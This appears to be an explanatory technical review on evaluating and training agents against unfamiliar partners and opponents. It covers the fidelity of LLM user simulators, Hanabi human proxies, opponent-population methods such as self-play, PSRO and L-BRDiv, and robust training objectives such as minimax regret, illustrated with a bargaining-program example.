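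Simulation scores rose with general capability in OpenAI's GPT series but not reliably in the other model families. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. All 31 models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, but these results give little reason to assume that newer models simulate customers better.

Better instructions did not help either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. It also showed emotion less often, despite being told to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

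The human data also has weaknesses. Participants played customers with assigned goals, and all lived in the United States. The researchers kept only conversations that a language model had judged to be good role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the model rejected careless or impatient people more often, the real gap is larger than the published one.

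### Training a classifier to find the difference

Counting can only find differences in behaviours that somebody thought to list, but a classifier can find others. Developers train it on labelled messages from both populations and test it on messages left out of training. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 1 means it always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

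Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (October 2026) used this test in *AUTOSIM* on simulated users of a conversational search engine. Simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message on average, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.88. They tried a one-line instruction to write about 12 words without pleasantries, examples of real messages, and an automatic search for better prompts. These brought message length close to that of real users, but none brought the AUC much below 0.85.

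Changing the model's weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model on real messages, then repeatedly had it generate new ones and trained it on those the classifier rated most human. The AUC fell to 0.45, which is no better than guessing. They also checked that a weak classifier was not the reason. A second classifier also couldn't separate the fine-tuned model's messages from real ones, but it could tell real messages from slightly more polite versions of them with an AUC of 0.99. Developers who report an AUC near 0.5 should run a control like this.

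Zerhoudi and colleagues' own test with three annotators casts some doubt on their conclusion that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user. Each annotator picked out the ordinary simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. Someone guessing would be right about 15 times, and would get 4 or fewer right in about one of every 30,000 such tests. The annotator who got 4 probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

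The more realistic simulator also led to a different verdict on the search engine. On the harder of two test collections, real users' own queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. For those same turns, the ordinary simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%. A developer relying on the ordinary simulator would have thought that the search engine worked for people it was failing. (The "real" users here were the organisers of the test collection, who wrote the messages themselves.)

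An AUC far from 0.5 does not show that the difference matters. In the test with 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used dashes in 59% of its messages under the standard prompt, while people used them in 1.7%. A classifier using only dashes would have an AUC of about $0.5+(0.59-0.017)/2=0.79$, although punctuation has no obvious effect on whether the agent can process a refund.

An AUC close to 0.5 can also hide a difference that matters a lot. Suppose the simulated customers of the bargaining program match real ones exactly, except that a share $x$ of the real customers are exploiters and none of the simulated ones are. The best possible classifier would recognise the exploiters and have to guess about everyone else, so its AUC would be

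$$x\cdot1+(1-x)\cdot0.5=0.5+\frac{x}{2}.$$

With 6% exploiters, which is enough to make Trusting the wrong policy, the classifier's AUC is 0.53, and most developers would consider that a pass. But the Dice score for broken promises would be 0. Developers should therefore count the behaviours that would change which policy is best, and use a classifier to look for differences they have not thought of.

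### Planted faults and customers who leave

A direct way to check a test of simulators is to break a simulator on purpose and see whether its score falls. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) did this with ten faults in simulated users who worked with an agent on web apps, games and similar projects. For example, some simulated users pursued a different goal, and others approved broken work or favoured one agent over the rest. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism, which matters most when comparing agents.

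The researchers also tried the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index on five of the faults. Even when every simulated user had the fault, this part separated faulty populations from sound ones with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.61. One fault, cutting conversations short, could make a simulation look better. Ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real users, so the fault brought the average conversation length closer to that of real users.

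Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore also check whether each simulated conversation keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the particular person it is supposed to represent. Their full set of measures detected all ten faults. They designed both the faults and the measures, so faults designed by someone else would be a harder test.

People in such comparisons often play a customer with an assigned goal, which leaves out customers who would have lost interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used 2,790 real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the preceding messages and had it write the customer's next one. A separate model rated the simulated message and the real one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding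 to buy).

On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for people who eventually bought and 0.40 points too keen for people who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. A bargaining program tested on such customers would get little practice with refusals, and pressure would seem to work better than it does.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The overall bias fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, which Chen takes as evidence that prompting is not the problem. However, even a perfect simulator would show some difference, because it cannot predict who will buy. Suppose half of the customers lose interest after a sales pitch and leave, and the other half buy. A perfect simulator would produce each reaction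 half the time, so it would seem too keen compared with the customers who left and not keen enough compared with those who bought. The overall bias is better evidence of a fault, and the new instruction removed most of it.

### Stand-ins for Hanabi players

In cooperative games, researchers often build simulated people from records of human play. Dizdarević and colleagues host "human proxies" of this sort on a server as test partners for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Each proxy began as a clone, a network trained to predict a Hanabi player's next action from everything the player had seen so far. Clones play badly in situations that are rare in the records. In three-player games, teams of clones scored zero 71% of the time, usually because three failed plays had ended the game.

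To make them sturdier, Dizdarević and colleagues had the clones play with copies of themselves and trained them to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{play}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

The first term falls as the team scores more points. The second grows as the proxy's action probabilities move away from those of the original clone. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The share of three-player games with a score of zero dropped to 0.27%.

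The researchers then checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. First, they paired proxies with clones, and most games went well, though some failed completely. Second, they had the proxies predict human moves in games held back from training. Both two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones they came from. Third, they compared the proxies with people on two averages, including how often players gave a hint when they could. In two-player games, people did so 47% of the time, and the two proxies did so 45% and 48% of the time.

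All three checks use games from one website, hanab.live, and none involves a person playing with a proxy, which Dizdarević and colleagues leave to future work. The players in these games follow a published system of conventions, so the proxies represent a trained community rather than people in general. The games released to contestants are even more selective. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, their average score is above 23, compared with 18.5 in a broader sample from the same site.

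The same paper reports that experienced people sometimes hint at one card to tell a partner to play a different one, and that none of the five levels of trained agents in the study learned to use such hints nearly as well. Plays that follow these hints make up only about 2% of plays in the released games, so a proxy that lacked this habit could still match the human averages almost exactly.

Records of people playing with each other also don't show how they behave with a machine. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how often each Hanabi play should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards they could see. When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, the expected failure rate with a human partner was 68.5%, and the actual rate was 22.3%. With AI partners, the expected rate was 72.2%, and the actual rate was 84.3%.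 One explanation is that people looked for a hidden message in hints that had none. The two groups of people were different, so the comparison is rough.

By the literal calculation, people took similar risks with three AI partners, but their plays failed 14.4% of the time with one and 34.4% with another. A proxy built from games between people has no examples of how people react to AI partners.

Developers should also check that their human records come from humans. Of 1,055 finished games that Fukushima and colleagues collected from hanab.live, 457 included plays by verified bots. After they also removed plays by accounts that looked like bots, 425 games remained.

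### Whether cross-play rankings hold with people

Many researchers skip human proxies and rank agents by cross-play, which pairs them with agents from separate training runs. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but there is little evidence that testing with people would give the same ranking. The Overcooked comparison by Wang and colleagues covered only five methods and two kitchens, and in one kitchen the ranking with self-play partners was almost unrelated to the ranking with people.

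*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a study designed to answer the question directly. Two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated training partners have human-like reaction delays of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and cannot perceive small changes in speed or tilt.

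In a pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues played alone, and the researchers compared them with the simulated players on 22 measures. They used the energy distance,

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2E|X-Y|-E|X-X'|-E|Y-Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are random players from one population and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. It subtracts the variety within each population from the distance between them, and it is zero only if the populations are identical. Ordinary agents were 7.41 from the people and the constrained ones 4.12, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The constrained agents were closer to people but too similar to one another. The time for which people held down the main engine had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds across players, compared with 49 for the agents.

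In cross-play, the agents trained with constrained partners averaged 250.8 points. Two established population-based methods averaged 251.7 and 244.4, and agents that had learned together averaged 227.7. The planned study will have 100 people play alone and with all four kinds of agent. It had not run in October 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The study may show whether the weakest method in cross-play is also the weakest with people, but it will probably be less useful for ranking the other three, which scored within 8 points of one another.

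Smaller tests with people are feasible. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* had 40 participants each play 35 one-minute episodes of Overcooked, enough to try seven methods in five kitchens. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the agent. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Testing only the first group would have made both the agent and the simulator look better than they were.

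## Widening the set of opponents used in training

Developers who know that their agent does badly against some opponents can train it against a wider set. Records of past encounters don't include the missing types, so most methods train the extra opponents as well. The methods differ in which missing types they can produce.

### A single opponent that never changes

The cheapest arrangement is to train against one fixed opponent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this with a language model that learned to buy products from a seller running on the same base model. If the two agreed on a price $P$, the buyer's reward was

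$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

where $B$ is the buyer's private budget and $C$ is the seller's private cost. A buyer with a budget of 50 who pays 35 for something that cost the seller 30 earns 0.75.

The seller's private cost varied across 802 training products, but its behaviour varied very little. Software also intercepted any offer the seller made below its cost. Without this rule, the buyer might have learned to exploit the seller's mistakes, which would not help against a seller who didn't make them. Liu and colleagues report that the buyer also did well against stronger sellers and hostile sellers that it had not met in training.

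*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from training carries over to a new opponent. Its agents represent a person in bargaining, complaints and applications, and know private facts, such as a budget, that the other side could use. During training, a fixed opponent model read each of the agent's replies, listed the private facts it could infer and wrote the next message. A judge model then scored the leakage, giving more weight to more damaging facts. The agent's reward was its usefulness to the person minus half the leakage score.

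The opponent in training was always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Huang and colleagues then tested the agents against Claude Haiku 4.5 as well:

| Agent | Opponent | Leakage before training (%) | Leakage after training (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 57.74 | 14.32 | 43.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (held out) | 54.13 | 16.58 | 37.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 37.03 | 3.67 | 33.36 |
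| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (held out) | 33.53 | 6.02 | 27.51 |

The held-out opponent preserved 86.5% of the reduction for the Qwen agent and 82.5% for the Llama agent. These figures are high for training against one opponent, but the test was fairly easy because the held-out opponent differed from the training opponent only in its underlying model, with the same goal and instructions. The judge also counts private facts that a reply states outright, regardless of who reads it, so some of the reduction was bound to carry over. The gain in usefulness carried over less evenly. For the Qwen agent, it was 6.4 points against the training opponent and 3.2 against the new one, while for the Llama agent it was 2.1 and 4.1.

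The choice of the single training opponent mattered a lot. A Qwen agent that trained against Claude Haiku 4.5 still had 37.28% leakage, compared with an average of 19.04% over three runs for agents that trained against Qwen3.5. Huang and colleagues tested both against Qwen3.5, which favours the agents that trained with it, and the Haiku figure comes from a single run. They also found that running one opponent at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a language model's output is) recovered 26% to 39% more private facts in total than running it at any one of those temperatures alone.

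### Self-play and earlier versions

In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the agent does. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. They trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) or on Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. In noughts and crosses, the fixed expert was a program that picks moves by simulating continuations of the game. In Kuhn poker, it was an equilibrium strategy. They scored every agent on six games, on a scale where 0 is the worst result observed and 100 the theoretical best. For competitive games, the table averages the scores from moving first and moving second.

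| Test game | Noughts and crosses, self-play | Noughts and crosses, fixed expert | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Leduc hold'em | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0.0 |

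The agent that trained against the fixed noughts-and-crosses expert did better on noughts and crosses, where the expert was one of the two test opponents. It did much worse on Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, about as well on Leduc hold'em, and better on Kuhn poker. The results also include a column of zeros, which Yuan and colleagues call "strategic mode collapse". The zeros are so uniform that the agent may have stopped producing valid moves, which is a different and worse failure than a bad strategy.

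These are new games rather than new opponents, so the table is only indirect evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar opponents. The Hanabi score comes from pairing the agent with a copy of itself.

Self-play cannot supply an opponent type that behaves unlike the current agent. It can also cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing a copy that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and it forgets each strategy as it learns the next. Larger games have such cycles too. In *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on competitive Pokémon battles, one trained agent beat a second 83 to 17, the second beat a third by the same score, and the third beat the first 62 to 38.

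A common remedy is to save copies of the agent during training and draw opponents from all of them at random. Angliss and colleagues call their version fictitious play. The saved copies add weaker players and abandoned strategies, so the agent has to remember how to play against them. However, the only opponent types they add are earlier versions of the agent.

### Policy-space response oracles

The saved copies in fictitious play all count equally, so a strategy that nobody would still use takes up as much training time as a dangerous one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from the paper in which Lanctot and colleagues measured joint policy correlation, choose the opponents by how the policies do against one another:

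1. Start with a pool of one or more policies.
2. Play every pair of policies in the pool against each other and enter the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy from the pool, and solve it to get a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, until it is roughly a best response to them.
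5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2. Stop when a new policy no longer does better than the pool's own solution.

The "oracle" is the training run in step 4, which supplies a best response. The rule in step 3 determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives something close to self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle, which Angliss and colleagues also tested.

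Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose the pool contains only rock, so the first new policy is paper. Under equal weights, the best response to rock and paper is paper again, and scissors isn't a best response until the pool contains at least two papers for every rock. Under equilibrium weights, paper gets all the weight because it beats rock, so the next policy is scissors. The equilibrium then gives each of the three a third of the weight, no reply can win on average, and the loop stops.

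PSRO can supply opponents that the developers have never met. Suppose the developers of the bargaining program start with a pool that contains only Trusting, and train a counterparty to earn as much as possible from it. The counterparty would probably become an exploiter, learning to accept the program's trust and give nothing back. The next program would then train against exploiters.

However, the loop adds only opponents that do well for themselves, so it would not add a counterparty who breaks off talks over a misunderstanding. It is also weaker in cooperative games, because the best response to an agent there is a partner that fits the agent's existing habits. The computation required also grows with the pool, since 30 policies make 435 pairs and each new policy has to play all the others.

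In the Pokémon experiments, none of the three weightings was clearly best. With 30 teams in training, self-play reached an Elo rating of 1508, fictitious play 1538 and double oracle 1514. When Angliss and colleagues started each method from a network trained to imitate human players, the ratings rose to 1612, 1647 and 1642. The imitation network alone reached 1361. Here, learning from human records made a much bigger difference than the rule for choosing opponents.

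### Populations trained to differ

Another approach is to train several opponents at once and reward them for being different from one another. Training them from different random seeds is simpler, but they may not differ much.

Jing, Li and colleagues, in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, add a bonus for recognisable behaviour. A classifier watches each game and guesses which member of the population is playing. At each step, policy $k$ receives

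$$\alpha r_t+\beta\left[\log q(k\mid h_t)-\log q(k\mid h_{t-1})\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $q(k\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right policy after the history $h_t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. If an action raises that probability from a sixth to a half, the bracket is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Policies therefore earn more by doing things that the others don't do.

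This can supply unusual styles that ordinary training would never reach because they score slightly lower. But, as with test partners, an easily recognised style can still call for the same response as the others.

Other methods define difference by results, training each partner to score well with one intended agent policy and badly with the policies intended for the other partners. This gets closer to what the agent needs to learn, but it can produce partners that sabotage the game whenever they detect a policy other than the intended one. An agent can learn to work with such a partner only if it finds the right sequence of actions by chance.

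### Covering the responses

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone choose training partners based on the responses that the agent could need. A minimum coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner, and removing any policy from it would leave some partner without one. For each policy in this set, the ideal training population has at least one partner to which that policy is a best response, so that the agent has a reason to learn every response. Wang and colleagues use the same idea to choose test partners in ZSC-Eval.

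In the bargaining example, if cooperators, hagglers and exploiters are the only types, the minimum coverage set is Trusting, Testing and Guarded. A training population without exploiters covers only two of the three, however many hagglers it contains. Developers don't need to include the exact type that the program will meet later, because any training opponent against which Guarded is best gives the program a reason to learn Guarded. The program still has to work out during play when to use it.

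One of Rahman and colleagues' test games shows how rewarding difference can go wrong. Two players choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Agent plays C** | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to a partner who always plays A is A, and likewise for B and C, so the minimum coverage set has three policies. Suppose a designer wants three partners and scores each candidate set by adding the payoffs of the intended pairs and subtracting $\alpha$ times the payoffs of the mismatched pairs. In the full set A, B, C, the intended pairs add up to $10+6+6=22$. The six mismatched pairs add up to 16, because the four that include C have a payoff of 4 each and the other two add nothing to the total. The set's score is therefore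 $22-16\alpha$.

The set A, B, B also gets 22 from its intended pairs. The two Bs earn 6 with each other in both directions and nothing with A, so the mismatched pairings add up to 12 and the score is $22-12\alpha$. This set scores higher than the complete one for every positive $\alpha$, and with $\alpha=0$, three copies of A score higher than both. The designer would therefore not choose the complete set at any setting of $\alpha$, and an agent that never trained with C will earn 4 from a partner who plays C when it could have earned 6.

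Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with a condition. Each agent policy must do better with its intended partner than with any other partner, and each partner must do better with its intended agent policy than with any other. A, B, C passes because 10, 6 and 6 are each the largest number in their row and column. A, B, B fails because each B's intended agent policy does equally well with the other B. The method learns the size of each penalty during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess $\alpha$.

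In this game, L-BRDiv consistently found all three policies, while two earlier methods that use a fixed penalty found only two. In a game where players meet at one of four corners with unequal payoffs, it was the only method to find all four. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found four in one run and five in the other three runs, more than the earlier methods.

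The agents that trained with L-BRDiv's partners scored higher with unfamiliar partners in these three games. In a fourth game, where every corner gave the same reward, one of the earlier methods did slightly better. The unfamiliar partners were scripts written by the researchers, and the games were small enough that they could know roughly how many responses existed. In a real negotiation, nobody knows this number, and the designer has to choose the population size in advance.

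### Generating opponents continually

Developers can keep producing new opponents and training the agent against them, instead of fixing the population once. Jing and colleagues built such a system around their diversity bonus. In each round, six policies play one another in random pairs and learn from the reward and bonus. The strongest then replaces the weakest. The system also trains a best response to each of the six policies and records how well each policy does against its best response.

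After 25 rounds, this produced 150 opponents. Jing and colleagues ranked them by how well each did against its best response and took 30 at equal intervals from the ranking, so that the training set included both weak and strong players.

They compared this set with 30 hand-written scripts and with 30 agents from separate self-play runs that had the same total amount of training. The agents under test used five different methods to learn to recognise and respond to opponents in a chase game, a foraging game and Overcooked. During testing, the opponent changed without warning every ten episodes. When the test opponents came from none of the training sets, agents trained with the generated opponents generally did better than agents trained with either alternative. Removing either the diversity bonus or the ordinary reward generally made the results worse. Larger sets of generated opponents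 usually helped, but in the chase game some of the learning methods got worse as the set grew.

The opponents in the set don't change once the system has made them. Jing and colleagues point out that agents trained this way may struggle against opponents that keep learning, as most people do.

### Balanced and skewed mixes

Widening the set of opponents means choosing how often the agent meets each one. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play three games of noughts and crosses in a row against the same opponent and to write notes to itself between games. Half of the training opponents were the search program that simulates continuations, and the other half played fixed patterns or at random.

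By the third game, the model succeeded in 67.2% of tests against the search program, compared with 57.8% for a version trained with more of the patterned players in the mix. The percentages in *MAGE* are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 games. If so, the gap of 9.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors. The gap could also arise simply because the skewed mix gave the model less practice against the search program.

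Yang and colleagues also trained a version against the search program alone, and it did slightly better than the mixed version against that program. But the mixed version needed fewer games to reach a 100% success rate against a stronger search program that simulates ten times as many continuations. Success here means a draw, since winning is nearly impossible. The stronger program uses the same algorithm as the weaker one, so it is only a slightly unfamiliar opponent. *MAGE* has no self-play version, so its results don't show whether a hand-made mix is better than self-play.

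When some opponents are much harder than others, reward is a poor measure of the agent's choices, because a loss to the search program might reflect better play than a win over a random player. In the same study, Yang and colleagues therefore compared each game with others against the same kind of opponent. When they mixed the kinds within each comparison group, the success rate fell from 67.2% to 54.7%, a larger drop than skewing the mix caused.

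### Thirty Pokémon teams

Angliss and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how much performance agents lose by training with more variety. In the Pokémon battles, each player brings a team of six creatures and chooses four of them for the match. There are roughly $10^{139}$ possible teams, and the right way to play depends heavily on both players' teams. They trained agents on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, picked the highest-rated agent for each number of teams, and played these agents against one another. In one test, both players used the single team that every agent had trained on, and in the other they used four teams that no agent had seen.

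| Match | Known team | New teams |
|---|---|---|
| 30-team agent v. 1-team agent | 8–92 | 67–33 |
| 10-team agent v. 1-team agent | 17–83 | 66–34 |
| 3-team agent v. 1-team agent | 21–79 | 45–55 |
| 30-team agent v. 10-team agent | 40–60 | 45–55 |

With training on 30 teams, the agent went from losing two to one on new teams to winning two to one, but it lost 92 games in 100 with the team that its specialist rival knew best. In a mix of new teams and that familiar team, the 30-team agent would win more than half its games only if more than about 71% of them used new teams, because $0.67\times0.71+0.08\times0.29$ is about 0.5. A developer who expects mostly familiar conditions would be better off with the specialist. Choosing between the two agents when the proportions are uncertain is a question about the training objective.

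The benefit doesn't grow steadily with the number of training teams. Training on three teams instead of one didn't improve results on new teams, and neither did going from 10 to 30, although a 55–45 score in 100 games could be due to luck. The highest-rated agents were also trained with different methods. The 1-team and 30-team agents both used fictitious play, so comparing them is fair, but the 10-team agent used double oracle and the 3-team agent used self-play.

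Part of the loss probably comes from having less practice with each team. If the agents all trained for the same number of steps, the 30-team agent had about a thirtieth as much practice with the known team as the specialist did. More training might therefore recover some of the loss.

In the second test, both players had new teams, but the opponent's way of playing still came from the same few training methods. This is like negotiating over new products with a familiar kind of counterparty. An opponent's team affects how it plays, so the result is somewhat relevant to unfamiliar types, but it doesn't show that the 30-team agent would do better against a player with unfamiliar habits.

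It didn't make the agent hard to beat. Angliss and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of the four agents, starting from the network that imitates people. After 3 million steps, every attacker won about 100% of its games.

### What extra opponents cost, and where they come from

The loss against familiar opponents also appears outside Pokémon. The noughts-and-crosses agent that trained by self-play scored 11 points lower on its own game than the one that trained against the fixed expert, and defensive training weakened the Go program in ordinary play. An agent with limited training time and memory has to give up some skill against the opponents it knows to prepare for others. Developers can track this loss by reporting scores against both the original opponents and held-out ones, and stop adding opponents when the original score falls faster than the held-out score rises.

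The other limit is harder to measure, because generated opponents come from the designer's own methods. The designer chooses the learning algorithm, the reward, the size of the population and which features count as differences. In the capture-the-flag study, even the method that kept adding its own champions to the pool won less often against programs it had not trained with. Rahman and colleagues wrote their own test partners, and Huang and colleagues gave the held-out opponent the same instructions as the one in training, so neither study tests opponents that an outsider devised.

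The rules of the simulation also exclude some opponents. If a simulated negotiation ends when both sides sign, no method in this section can produce a counterparty who reopens the price afterwards, even though the bargaining program's developers have already met one. Someone who knows that counterparties do this first has to change the rules to allow it.

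## Choosing a training objective when the mix of types is uncertain

After adding exploiters to the training set, the developers of the bargaining program still have to decide how much exploiters should count. They do this by choosing an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. The usual objective is the average score over the training opponents, which depends on the share the developers give to each type. If they are unsure of the shares, they can choose an objective that depends on them less.

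*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) sorts training objectives by how much the designer trusts the nominal type distribution. The designer can treat it as exact, roughly right, useful only for identifying which types are rare, or worthless.

### Trusting the estimated shares

A designer who takes the nominal distribution $p$ as exact looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff:

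$$\max_\pi\ \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

With 70% cooperators, 30% hagglers and no exploiters, that policy is Trusting, which earns 8.2.

Developers who worry about exploiters could keep this objective and include a share of exploiters in the mix. They don't need to be certain of the share, because only its expected value matters. If they think it equally likely that exploiters make up none of the population or 20% of it, replacing cooperators, then Trusting earns 6.2 on average and Testing earns 6.8, the same as if the share were known to be 10%. But the estimate is hard to defend. A colleague who thinks the share is 3% would choose Trusting, and the records may not show who is right. The share can also change once counterparties learn which policy the program uses.

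A designer who thinks the distribution is only roughly right can prepare for the worst mix in a set $\mathcal P$ of nearby ones:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_\theta q(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) applies two common definitions of "nearby" to uncertainty about how an environment behaves, and both also work for uncertainty about the mix of types. Under contamination, a fraction $\rho$ of the population can have any mix of types and the rest follows the nominal distribution. Under total variation, up to a fraction $\rho$ of the probability can move from some types to others.

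The worst mix for both Trusting and Testing is the one with the most exploiters. Under contamination, exploiters replace the other two types in proportion to their shares, and under total variation they replace cooperators. Testing is therefore better than Trusting once $\rho$ exceeds the thresholds already calculated for these cases, about 6.3% under contamination and 5.7% under total variation. With this method, the choice between the two programs depends on the size of $\rho$ instead of the share of exploiters.

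Records of past encounters can help set $\rho$. After 100 independent encounters without an exploiter, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of exploiters is about 3%, and the developers would keep Trusting. After only 20, the limit is about 14%, and they would choose Testing.

Aggarwal and How object that a population can change far more than any set of nearby mixes allows. In their example, an opponent hides a flag in one of three places, and the shares go from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0, 0.05, 0.95). A set that includes this change must allow 65% of the probability to move, so the original estimate does little to limit the set.

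### Ignoring the shares

A designer who doesn't trust the shares at all can maximise the payoff against the worst type:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\theta\ U(\pi,\theta).$$

Alternatively, the designer can minimise the highest regret, an objective called minimax regret:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ R(\pi,\theta).$$

In the bargaining example, with exploiters on the list and a single fixed policy, the two objectives lead to different choices, and neither choice is Trusting:

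| Policy | Expected payoff, nominal mix | Lowest payoff | Regret against cooperator, haggler, exploiter | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | **8.2** | −10 | 0, 2, 13 | 13 |
| Testing | 7.4 | 2 | 2, 0, 1 | **2** |
| Guarded | 3.0 | **3** | 7, 3, 0 | 7 |

The worst-case objective leads to Guarded, as did choosing by the lowest score over a test set. Minimax regret leads to Testing, which is never more than 2 points behind the best response.

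*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012; first presented at a conference in 2004) brought minimax regret into games with hidden types. Hyafil and Boutilier drop Harsanyi's assumption that everyone knows the distribution of types, and assume that players know only which types are possible. For example, a bidder may know that a rival values an item at between 50 and 80 without knowing which values are more likely. In their equilibrium, each player's strategy minimises that player's highest possible regret, given the others' strategies. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in finite games if players can choose their actions at random.

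Randomising also helps the bargaining program a little. If it uses Trusting with probability 1/14 and Testing otherwise, its highest regret falls from 2 to about 1.86.

Villin and colleagues recommend maximising the worst-case payoff when the payoff must never fall below some level, as in surgery, and minimising regret when the aim is to stay close to the best possible result. To train for either objective, they shift the mix of partners towards those that give the lowest payoff or the highest regret, while improving the policy against the current mix. They report that this produced more robust policies than self-play, fictitious play or training on a uniform mix, even with partners that adapt.

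### What a regret bound guarantees

A low maximum regret puts a floor under the payoff for every possible mix. Write $B(\theta)$ for the payoff of the best response to type $\theta$. A policy's payoff against a type is $B(\theta)$ minus its regret, so for any mix $q$,

$$U(\pi,q)=\sum_\theta q(\theta)B(\theta)-\sum_\theta q(\theta)R(\pi,\theta)\ \ge\ \sum_\theta q(\theta)B(\theta)-\max_\theta R(\pi,\theta).$$

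The inequality holds because an average of regrets can't exceed the largest one.

The hidden population in the example has 50% cooperators, 25% hagglers and 25% exploiters. An owner who always knew the type would average $0.5\times10+0.25\times6+0.25\times3=7.25$. Testing therefore earns at least $7.25-2=5.25$, and it actually earns 6.0. The same formula gives lower bounds of −5.75 for Trusting and 0.25 for Guarded, which actually earn 3.5 and 3.

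The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the smallest maximum regret has the highest floor for every mix. A policy earns exactly its floor when the whole population is of the type on which its regret is largest. For example, Testing's floor is 8 when all opponents are cooperators, and it earns 8.

The floor also depends on the population mix, whereas the worst-case objective's floor for Guarded is 3 under any mix. If every opponent were an exploiter, the regret bound would guarantee Testing only 1. The bound also doesn't imply that Testing is the best policy for any particular mix. On the nominal mix, Testing earns 0.8 less than Trusting in exchange for the protection.

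### Two weaknesses of regret

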